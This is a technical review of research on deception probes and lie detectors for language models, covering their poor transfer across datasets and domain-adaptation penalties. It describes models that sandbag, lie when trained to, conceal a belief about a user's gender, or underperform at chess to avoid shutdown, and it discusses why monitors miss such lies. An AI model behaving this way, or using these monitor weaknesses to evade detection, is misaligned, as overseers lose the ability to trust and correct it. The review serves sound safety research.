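The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, rebuilds the probes and describes their two training sets. In the first, scientific facts from Azaria and Mitchell's statements each appear twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so the two classes differ only in the instruction. The probe reads every token of the fact except the last five, presumably because up to that point a dishonest speaker could still make the sentence false. The second set consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

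Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their tests included role-played deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and a scenario in which a trading bot acts on an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. With the threshold set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

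In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its tokens' scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the replies. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of role-played deception that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

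Differences in reply length could explain why the pooled threshold was too low. In a hypothetical set of 100 ordinary replies, 97 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and three have five tokens each, all scoring 2. The short replies supply only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 0. A threshold just above 0 then flags three replies in 100 instead of one. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of deception caught.

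The choice of training set may matter more. In a small, informal replication posted on a web forum in 2026, a researcher trained probes on Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging dialogues, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model's probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on unseen dialogues from their training dataset. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, as some of Kumar's probes did.

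This doesn't contradict the original results, which come from a much larger model and different training sets. The small models were also given dialogues written by the 70B model, so the labels mark another model's deception. The role-play dialogues are free conversation, whereas the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's sandbagging probe reached at least 0.99 on its own dataset, which suggests that some cue in the dataset makes the classes easy to separate.

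### What the instruction contributes

If the only difference between honest and dishonest training examples is an instruction, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with lies that models generated while playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist and a Ptolemaic astronomer. Three models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses after filtering.

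In the first test, each response followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the researchers put both the true and the false response after the character's prompt. The third test used a formatting rule. For instance, the model was asked to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer appeared in round brackets while a wrong one appeared in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

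| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played honesty and deception (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
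| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's instructed-facts probe loses all its ability to rank the answers once both classes have the same prompt. The role-play probe loses much less. The second test removes the prompt as a cue, but after a conspiracy theorist's prompt, the true answer is also less probable and disobeys the prompt, because the character wouldn't give it. A probe that associates truth with probable text or text that follows the prompt will therefore rank the answers wrongly.

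Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes track obedience to instructions. The formatting test supports this, since the first four probes in the table all favor the wrong answer that follows the instruction. But the test is poor at predicting which probes fail with the characters. The DolusChat probe does worst on the formatting test but scores 0.901 when both answers follow the character's prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may be different features, or something else may explain the collapse of the instructed-facts probe.

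The last row is the researchers' own probe. They wrote the instruction to answer wrongly so that truth and obedience would conflict in training, and supplied both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is more informative, because no characters appeared in training. The probe was trained only on supplied answers, yet it did better than the others on lies the model had generated. Where the words came from evidently mattered less here than which other features correlated with the label.

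The wording of the instruction also has a large effect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance to the choice of honest and dishonest instructions. They infer that the instructions capture deceptive intent, but we would also expect the wording to matter if the probes detected obedience. Their best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. A developer could hope to match that only by knowing in advance what type of deception to expect.

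### Lies without an instruction

A deception monitor has to detect lies that the model wasn't told to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario and a fact that the model could reveal or conceal. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

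| Training examples | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels may have made the probe rely less on features of one setting. Reliance on the instruction as a dataset cue would also produce this asymmetry. The instruction determines the label in the instructed dataset and is absent from the spontaneous one, so only a probe trained on instructed deception could learn to rely on it.

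The 0.918 somewhat overstates how well the probe transfers. It comes from the best combination of token positions, training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the response, which a developer without labelled spontaneous lies couldn't have known to choose. The same model, GPT-5 mini, also wrote the scenarios for both datasets. Training on instructed examples didn't prepare a classifier to recognise types of lie, either. One trained to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies correctly identified 99.5% of the honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

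Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested deception probes on lies that models had learnt through fine-tuning. They trained 13 such models, covering seven hidden behaviours, and fitted an Apollo-style probe to each. One model assumes that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The reasoning it writes out before answering shows both the belief and the decision to deny it.

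On lies prompted by a wide range of system prompts, the probes had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly) of 0.85. On the trained-in lies it was 0.52, barely above chance. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not. In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold, so the threshold set on ordinary replies was probably also poorly placed for the trained-in lies.

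Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the main cause of this failure. When Cooney and colleagues instead used a system prompt to give an ordinary model the gender behaviour, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 and its balanced accuracy was 0.5. The lie was just as hard to detect, even though the model was now following a prompt, as it was in the probe's training examples. Denying what it knows about a user may be too unlike reciting a scientific fact dishonestly.

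Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to select replies for expensive review. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, they found that a mismatch between the probe's training data and the replies it screened could raise false positives to impractical levels.

### Lies elicited from the models themselves

If off-policy examples are the main problem, training on lies that the monitored model generates should help. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this idea with 12 ways of getting models to lie. In some, the researchers asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. In others, models underperformed at chess to avoid a threatened shutdown, or gave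 a plausible explanation for an answer they had really chosen because it was marked with a star.

Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, as lie detectors. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to teach the models to read a transcript and predict the answer to a question such as "Did you lie?" They trained on half of the lie types and held out the rest for testing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 for lie types included in training. For the held-out types, the AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the original model with a good prompt.

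Generating the lies on-policy wasn't enough to make the detectors transfer reliably. We don't know how much it helped, because the study didn't include detectors trained on off-policy versions of the same lies. Detectors transferred better between settings that looked alike. Training on a model's false claims that it couldn't read ASCII art helped to detect sandbagging at chess, since in both cases the model claims to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and combining several types of lie didn't improve detection of new types.

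Probes might not fail in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. When it explains an answer it chose because of the star, it may be inventing a plausible reason without concealing anything. If so, a detector that relies on the model's self-reports would struggle, but a probe might still detect the star's influence in the activations. On the other hand, fine-tuning can learn much more complicated rules than a linear probe can, so the limits of a linear boundary can't explain the failure.

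Probes also did poorly on *Liars' Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that contains both prompted and trained-in lies. Apollo-style probes had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. So did a classifier that uses only the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that the difficulty is not confined to methods that use activations.

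Asking a capable model to identify lies can work better than either kind of trained detector. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, Qwen3-235B did so with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, while smaller models were near chance. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise reports that asking a censored model to classify its own answer is a strong baseline, and that probes are a faster alternative that needs less compute. But a model that is trying to hide its deception might also answer falsely when asked about it.

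### When the labels are uncertain

A detector can also score badly because the test labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently call strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

The first objection is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learnt a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, a researcher has to find out how the model would behave if its beliefs about the listener were different. There is no strong reason to expect reflexes and strategies to look alike in the activations, so a perfect detector of strategic deception might correctly ignore many examples labelled deceptive.

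A second difficulty is that a model that seems deceptive may only be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt in which a secret-service agent must tell the president whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may not have intended to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario in Apollo's tests, where the prompt gives the model an elaborate identity as a trading bot.

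A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK prompt. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen. If so, its claim to be Qwen was honest, even though a researcher who compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

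We can calculate how much wrong labels would lower a score. Suppose that a share $e_1$ of the examples labelled deceptive are really honest, that a share $e_2$ of those labelled honest are really deceptive, and that these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class. If the detector's AUROC with correct labels is $A$, the measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=\frac12+\left(A-\frac12\right)(1-e_1-e_2).$$

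Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one *Liars' Bench* setting, in which models face pressure to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checker's labels differed from the dataset's on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If the dataset is wrong in all these cases, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.77, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 would measure 0.71. This is only a rough estimate because the checker also makes mistakes, but an effect this large is enough to make a good detector look mediocre.

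Random errors pull scores towards 0.5 but don't push them below it unless the two error rates add up to more than 1. The scores of 0.157 to 0.273 in the forum replication must therefore have another cause, such as a reversed dataset cue.

Hopkins and colleagues' final labels cannot contain many random errors either. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, but an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar lie types is possible only if the remaining random error rates add up to at most 0.10. A high AUROC does not rule out systematic errors, however. If a dataset labels every role-played falsehood a lie, a detector can learn to recognise role-play, score well on that dataset, and fail on one where the labels follow a different rule. Wrong labels can therefore raise the score on the training dataset as well as lower it on a new one.

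Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing a target that is easier to verify. Von Klinski and colleagues ask only whether a response contradicts what the default assistant says, so it doesn't matter whether a model playing a flat-earther "believes" in a flat earth. Apollo's instructed-facts probe still fails on that target when the prompt is held constant, though it wasn't designed to detect falsehoods told in character. Cooney and colleagues keep belief in the definition of deception and look for evidence of it in the model's written reasoning. Their probes' AUROC still fell to 0.75, so unverified beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation for poor transfer. But this check can confirm only lies that a model reveals, so the test set would leave out a model that deceives without writing down its reasoning.

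## Losses that penalise differences between datasets

In ordinary training, a probe pays nothing for using a dataset cue as long as the cue helps to separate the classes. One remedy, which comes from research on image recognition and other kinds of machine learning, is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$L(w)=L_{\text{class}}(w)+\gamma\,D(w).$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss on labelled examples, $D$ measures how much the probe's behaviour differs between datasets, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The hope is that a feature that behaves similarly on every available dataset will do the same on a new one.

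The language model is frozen, so its activations are fixed. The penalty can change only the probe direction or an encoder, a small trainable network that turns each activation into a shorter list of features for the classifier.

### Penalties that match distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average feature vectors of two datasets. If $z$ is the output of the encoder, or simply the probe's score, then

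$$D_{\text{MMD}}=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\phi(z_i)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j\in B}\phi(z_j)\right\rVert^2.$$

The function $\phi$ determines which features are averaged. In the simplest case, the linear kernel, $\phi(z)=z$ and the penalty compares only the means. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list of features, and its penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

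Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares covariances instead of means. With $k$ features and covariance matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$, the penalty is

$$D_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

Domain-adversarial training has no fixed measure of distance. An extra classifier, the adversary $a$, learns to guess from the encoder's output which dataset an example came from, while the encoder $f$ learns to make that guess harder:

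$$\min_{f,c}\;\Big[L_{\text{class}}(c,f)-\gamma\,\min_a L_{\text{dataset}}(a,f)\Big].$$

The classifier $c$ predicts the actual label. Training succeeds when the adversary does no better than chance. Unlike linear MMD, this penalty doesn't fall when the encoder merely shrinks all its outputs, because the adversary can scale them up again.

All three penalties need labels from only one dataset, so a developer can apply them to a labelled training dataset and unlabelled texts from the setting where the probe will be used. The developer can also use them to compare several training datasets with one another, which requires no data from that setting.

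Without labels from the new dataset, though, none of these losses can detect a cue whose relation to the label has reversed. In the toy example of negation, where the coordinates are truth and association, the class means differ by $(1,2)$ on plain statements and by $(1,-2)$ on negated ones. If half the statements in each dataset are true, the two datasets have the same overall mean. Linear MMD is then zero for every probe, so penalising it leaves the AUROC of the mass-mean probe trained on plain statements at 0.17 on negated ones.

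CORAL does worse. The variance of the probe's score differs between the two datasets by $2w_1w_2$, so a strong penalty forces one of the weights to zero, and the probe then uses only truth or only association. The labelled plain statements favour association because its class averages are further apart. The resulting probe achieves 0.92 on plain statements and 0.08 on negated ones. Gaussian MMD and an adversary would also allow a probe that uses only association, because association has exactly the same distribution in both datasets.

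### Penalties that compare labelled datasets

Invariant risk minimisation needs labels from at least two training datasets but no data from the new one. It looks for features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every dataset. The usual practical version multiplies the probe's scores by a number $s$ and measures whether a value other than 1 would lower the loss $R_e$ on each dataset $e$:

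$$D_{\text{IRM}}=\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{ds}R_e(s\,w)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2.$$

In the negation example, with squared-error loss and labels of $\pm1$, the only nonzero probe with zero penalty on both datasets is $(0.4,0)$, which depends only on truth.

A mass-mean probe trained on equal numbers of plain and negated statements would find the truth direction without a penalty. The penalty helps when the numbers are unequal. If 90% of the statements are plain, the mass-mean direction is $(1,1.6)$ and its AUROC on negated statements is 0.20. The invariance penalty still favours the truth direction, because it treats each dataset separately, whatever its size.

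However, a cue that is equally reliable in every training dataset receives no penalty. Each dataset also adds only one condition on the probe, and activations have thousands of coordinates, so a few datasets leave many directions that satisfy all the conditions. Single-class datasets hardly help, because a probe that recognises an entirely malicious dataset and flags everything in it has almost no loss there, and rescaling its scores barely changes that loss.

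Worst-group training minimises the loss on whichever dataset the probe handles worst:

$$\min_w\max_e R_e(w).$$

Minimising the worst-case loss also favours truth alone in the negation example, because any weight on association raises the loss on one of the two datasets. A low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on any mixture of the training datasets, but not on a format that none of them contains. The method also has no effect if the probe fits every training example perfectly, because no dataset is then worse than the others. A linear probe with thousands of weights can easily fit this well, so the method needs a strong L2 penalty.

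| Method | What it compares | What it needs from the new dataset | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Means or whole distributions | Unlabelled examples, or nothing if it compares training datasets | Similar class shares and no reversed cues |
| CORAL | Covariances | The same | The same |
| Domain-adversarial training | Whole distributions | The same | The same |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The best scaling of the scores in each labelled dataset | Nothing | Cues vary among the training datasets |
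| Worst-group training | Losses on labelled datasets | Nothing | The new dataset resembles a mixture of the training datasets |

### What mean matching does to a linear probe

For a linear probe on frozen activations, linear MMD has a very simple form. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average activations of datasets $A$ and $B$. The average scores are $w^\top m_A+b$ and $w^\top m_B+b$, so the offset cancels and the penalty is

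$$D=\left(w^\top(m_A-m_B)\right)^2=(w^\top\Delta)^2,\qquad \Delta=m_A-m_B.$$

As $\gamma$ grows, any probe with a nonzero $w^\top\Delta$ becomes too costly, and in the limit $w$ must be at right angles to $\Delta$. Training such a probe is equivalent to removing the component along $\Delta$ from every activation,

$$h\mapsto h-\frac{\Delta^\top h}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta,$$

and then training in the ordinary way.

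A weaker penalty does part of the same thing. Suppose that the noise has unit variance in every coordinate and that, without a penalty, the probe direction is the difference $d$ between the class averages. We can obtain that direction by maximising $w^\top d-\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$. Subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(w^\top\Delta)^2$ gives

$$w=d-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta^\top d}{1+\gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta.$$

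Mean matching shrinks the probe's component along $\Delta$ to $1/(1+\gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert^2)$ of its former size and leaves the other components unchanged, so it gradually removes that one direction from the probe as $\gamma$ grows.

This is harmless if the datasets differ only in format, but it causes trouble if they also differ in their share of true statements, because a good truth probe should then give them different average scores. Suppose true statements score $+1$ and false ones $-1$, and 80% of dataset $A$ is true but only 20% of dataset $B$. The average scores are 0.6 and $-0.6$. Shifting both averages to zero moves the true statements in $A$ from 1 to 0.4 and the false ones in $B$ from $-1$ to $-0.4$, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 0.8.

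A linear probe cannot shift one dataset's scores directly, so it must use another feature that differs between the datasets. Let the second coordinate represent the source, with an average of $+3$ in $A$ and $-3$ in $B$, and let both coordinates have unit noise. Then $\Delta=(1.2,6)$, and the only direction perpendicular to it is $(5,-1)$. The penalised probe therefore still uses the source, giving it a small negative weight to cancel the effect of the datasets' different shares of true statements.

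The next table gives AUROCs for several probes, assuming that the two datasets are equally large.

| Probe direction | Within either dataset | True in A against false in B | Both datasets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, (1, 1.8) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fisher's discriminant, (1, 0.27) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Truth only, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After mean matching, (5, −1) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

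Mean matching greatly improves the mass-mean probe's ranking within each dataset, and would do the same on a new dataset from a single source. However, it worsens the pooled ranking, which matters to developers who apply one threshold to texts from many sources. Fisher's discriminant gets most of the benefit without a penalty, because both datasets contain true and false statements, which shows that source does not reliably predict truth. The mean-matching penalty even rules out the truth-only probe, whose average scores legitimately differ between the datasets.

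In the extreme case, every training statement in $A$ is true and every one in $B$ is false, so the difference between the datasets is also the difference between the classes. Once that difference is removed, true and false statements have the same average along every remaining direction, and a mass-mean probe can't get a direction or its sign from the labels.

### Aligning each class separately

The natural reply is to compare like with like, matching the true statements in $A$ to those in $B$ and the false ones to the false ones:

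$$D=\left(w^\top(m_A^+-m_B^+)\right)^2+\left(w^\top(m_A^--m_B^-)\right)^2.$$

In the example with unequal class shares, both differences are $(0,6)$, so a strong penalty removes the source but not truth. The penalty also works for negation, where the true averages differ by $(0,2)$ and the false ones by $(0,-2)$, so it removes association and the probe scores 0.76 on both kinds of statement.

This version needs labels from both datasets, and both classes in each. If the target data is unlabelled, the developer can use the probe's predictions as provisional labels, but this depends on the probe already transferring fairly well. A probe with an AUROC of 0.17 would label most negated statements wrongly, and aligning the classes by those labels would match true statements in one dataset to false ones in the other.

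Correct labels may also be too few to estimate the class averages well. With 50 examples of each class from each dataset and unit noise in each of 4,096 coordinates, the noise in the estimated difference between two class averages has an expected squared length of $2\times4096/50=164$. The true difference, of length 6, has a squared length of only 36. Removing the estimated direction would therefore eliminate only about a fifth of the source's effect along its own axis. The estimate should be better in practice, because real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions.

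Theory shows why matching distributions without labels can't be a general solution. Ben-David and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that, leaving aside sampling error, has the form

$$\varepsilon_B\le\varepsilon_A+\text{distance}(A,B)+\lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are a classifier's error rates on the labelled and the new dataset, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Alignment reduces the distance and training reduces $\varepsilon_A$, but neither controls $\lambda$. In the negation example, a classifier that uses only truth has a combined error of 0.62. One that uses only association always has a combined error of 1, because every statement it gets right in one dataset has a counterpart it gets wrong in the other. Keeping only association therefore makes the distance zero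 but raises $\lambda$ to 1, so the bound no longer limits $\varepsilon_B$.

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved that aligned features must lead to errors when class shares differ. A simple version takes only a few lines. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, the classifier flags the same share $q$ of each. When a share $\pi_A$ of dataset $A$ is positive, at least $|\pi_A-q|$ of its labels must be wrong, and likewise for $B$. Therefore

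$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ge|\pi_A-\pi_B|.$$

With shares of 80% and 20%, the average error is at least 30%, even if the original activations separate the classes perfectly.

### Tests on malicious-prompt probes

Fomin tested several of these remedies on the 17 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. An ordinary linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 81.8% of the held-out prompts correctly. The table gives the overall change from each intervention, in percentage points. The last test used Gemma-3-27B, and all the others used Llama-3.1-8B.

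| Intervention | Change |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Removing 16 random directions, as a control | −0.02 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts by dataset | 0.0 |
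| Removing shortcut SAE features | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to recovering the 8.4 points of AUROC lost on held-out datasets. They are probably changes in accuracy rather than AUROC, since Fomin also reports them for datasets with only one class, where AUROC is undefined. If so, they reflect both changes in ranking and shifts of the scores relative to the threshold.

The overall changes were small, but the changes on individual datasets were large. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, from 71.4% to 92.8%, and lowered accuracy on InjecAgent from 98.9% to 64.5%. Every prompt in both datasets is malicious, so accuracy is the share of prompts that score above the threshold. Removing directions that distinguish datasets could easily produce these changes by raising all of LLMail's scores and lowering all of InjecAgent's. The results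 therefore don't show that the probe became better at recognising attacks in emails or worse at recognising them in tool outputs.

InjecAgent can't account for the overall loss, because it supplies only about 1% of the prompts. If the total weights datasets by size, LLMail and InjecAgent together added about 1.7 points, so the other 15 datasets must have lost nearly 4 points on average.

Fomin found the 16 directions by training a linear classifier to tell the 17 datasets apart and taking the main directions in its weights. Training this classifier requires prompts from all 17, apparently including the dataset left out of the malicious-prompt probe's training. The projection thus seems to have had the advantage of unlabelled target data and still lowered overall accuracy.

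Fomin attributes the loss to overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that identify attacks. Part of the evidence is that 9.2% of the probe's weight lies within the 16 dataset directions. This is a share of the probe's squared length, since the figure for random directions matches 16 divided by 4,096, the number of coordinates. The part of the probe within the dataset directions therefore has about 30% of the probe's length. Its effect on the scores could be larger still if the activations vary widely along those directions.

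But removing 16 random directions is a weak control. Activations usually vary along a small number of directions, and 16 random ones would contain very little of that variation, so removing them was bound to do almost no harm. A better control would remove 16 high-variance directions chosen without regard to datasets. This would show whether the damage comes from losing information about datasets or from losing a large part of the activation.

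Some overlap is also unavoidable because many of the benchmark's datasets contain only one class. The dataset sizes and class shares imply that about three-quarters of the variance in the labels is between datasets. Even a perfect detector would average 1 on some datasets and 0 on others, and a penalty on differences between datasets would count against it. The overlap may therefore come from the choice of datasets as much as from the model's activations. Fomin says that the results are consistent with overlap but don't prove that the two kinds of information are causally entangled.

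Domain-adversarial training has the same problem. It raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 points on the password-extraction dataset. Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

Reweighting changes how much each dataset counts in training, but a prompt's dataset still predicts its label. HarmBench has 400 prompts and BIPIA has 15,000, so under inverse weighting one HarmBench prompt counts as much as 37.5 BIPIA prompts. Every HarmBench prompt is still malicious, so a probe can still classify them correctly by recognising the dataset. An overall score that weights datasets by size will also tend to favour the unweighted probe, which trains on nearly the same weighting.

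Removing shortcut SAE features was the only intervention Fomin found to help consistently, and it gained 0.7 points. That gain may be slightly inflated, because identifying the shortcuts requires a probe trained on every dataset, including the labels of the one later used for testing. A developer facing a new dataset wouldn't have those labels.

These experiments are a reasonable test of what happens when a developer applies standard methods to an ordinary collection of public datasets, and they show that the methods don't help much. Most of the datasets lack one of the classes, however, so the experiments are a poor test of class-conditional alignment.

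### Alignment between models

MMD has worked better for transfer between models. In *FacLens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it wrongly. They wanted to reuse one model's labels for another, since collecting labels means having each model answer thousands of questions. They used four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B) and questions from three datasets.

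The probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, taken from a middle layer. A three-layer encoder turns it into 256 features, and a linear classifier makes the prediction. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same model, its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. It was about 0.70 on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users.

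Wang and colleagues transferred the probe by adding the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two models' features to the classification loss on the labelled model. They report that the adapted probes worked well, while direct transfer gave unsatisfactory results. A linear kernel tended to do better than a Gaussian one.

Poor results before adaptation are unsurprising when a probe is moved between separately trained models. The models don't necessarily represent the same things in the same coordinates, so a direction from one has no obvious meaning in the other. Between two tasks in the same model, the coordinates are shared, and the problem is that the probe relies on the wrong ones. Successful transfer between models is therefore weak evidence about transfer between tasks.

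Each training batch in the experiment also contained the same questions for both models, so any difference between the average features came from the models rather than from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues found that this pairing improved the results substantially, most of all on the varied Natural Questions dataset. Transfer between tasks such as trivia and arithmetic lacks this advantage, because the questions themselves are different.

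The models' error rates were fairly similar too. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 was wrong 57% of the time, Mistral 56% and Llama 3 48%. These rates differ by at most 9 points, so aligning the features needn't cause many probe errors. Qwen2, the smallest model, was wrong 76% of the time. By the simple bound above, if the features for Llama 3 and Qwen2 were perfectly aligned, a probe's error rates on the two models would add up to at least 28 points. Wang and colleagues found better transfer between models of similar size. Class shares may be part of the reason, although Qwen2 also has shorter activations and needed an extra layer to match the others.

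They justify alignment with a different experiment, in which one probe trained on all four models together did about as well on each model as a probe trained on that model alone. They infer that the relation between features and errors is similar across models. But the combined probe could also do well if the relations were completely different, as long as the models' activations occupy separate regions. The probe could then separate the activations by model and apply a different rule to each. Their derivation excludes this case by assuming that the regions overlap. But Fomin found that even datasets within a single model are easy to tell apart, and activations from different models are probably easier still.

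Wang and colleagues ran a small test on new questions, without any alignment, using a demonstration version of the probe. They trained it on PopQA and another set of entity questions, used Natural Questions for validation, and asked 22 volunteers to try it with their own questions. The volunteers judged 71% of its 680 predictions correct and 19% wrong, and the rest were "unsure" outputs. We can't compare this with guessing without knowing what share of the questions the models got wrong.

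### Methods that resemble these penalties

Some methods for improving transfer don't add an alignment penalty to the loss. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own hallucination detector, which follows a probe's score through a conversation, with two such methods, PRISM and ICR Probe, which it classes as specialised for transfer. PRISM uses a prompt to guide the model's internal states before a classifier reads them. ICR Probe tracks how the internal states change across layers.

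Each trained detector learnt from one of six datasets and was tested on the other five. In Llama-3.1-8B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an average AUROC of 0.576, a mass-mean probe 0.564, PRISM 0.703 and ICR Probe 0.744. PRISM used Azaria and Mitchell's classifier here, so changing the classifier's input raised its average AUROC by about 0.13. This suggests that changing the input is more promising than changing the loss, though the study doesn't include MMD, CORAL or adversarial training. The best detector that needed no training scored 0.702 in this model, almost the same as PRISM.

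Another penalty concerns disturbances to individual examples. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, start from the idea that a model's knowledge is stable where small changes to the input leave the answer correct, and that hallucinations occur mainly near the edges of such regions. They alter each input by substituting words, inserting random tokens or adding noise to the hidden states, and measure the size of the change as

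$$\delta=1-\cos(h,h_\delta),$$

where $h_\delta$ is the altered activation. If $V(h,\delta)$ is the probe's confidence that the model is right, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\delta}\right)\right].$$

The penalty applies whenever confidence rises with the size of the disturbance. It doesn't require a second dataset or target data, but it would help with transfer only if features that are stable under such disturbances are also less specific to a dataset.

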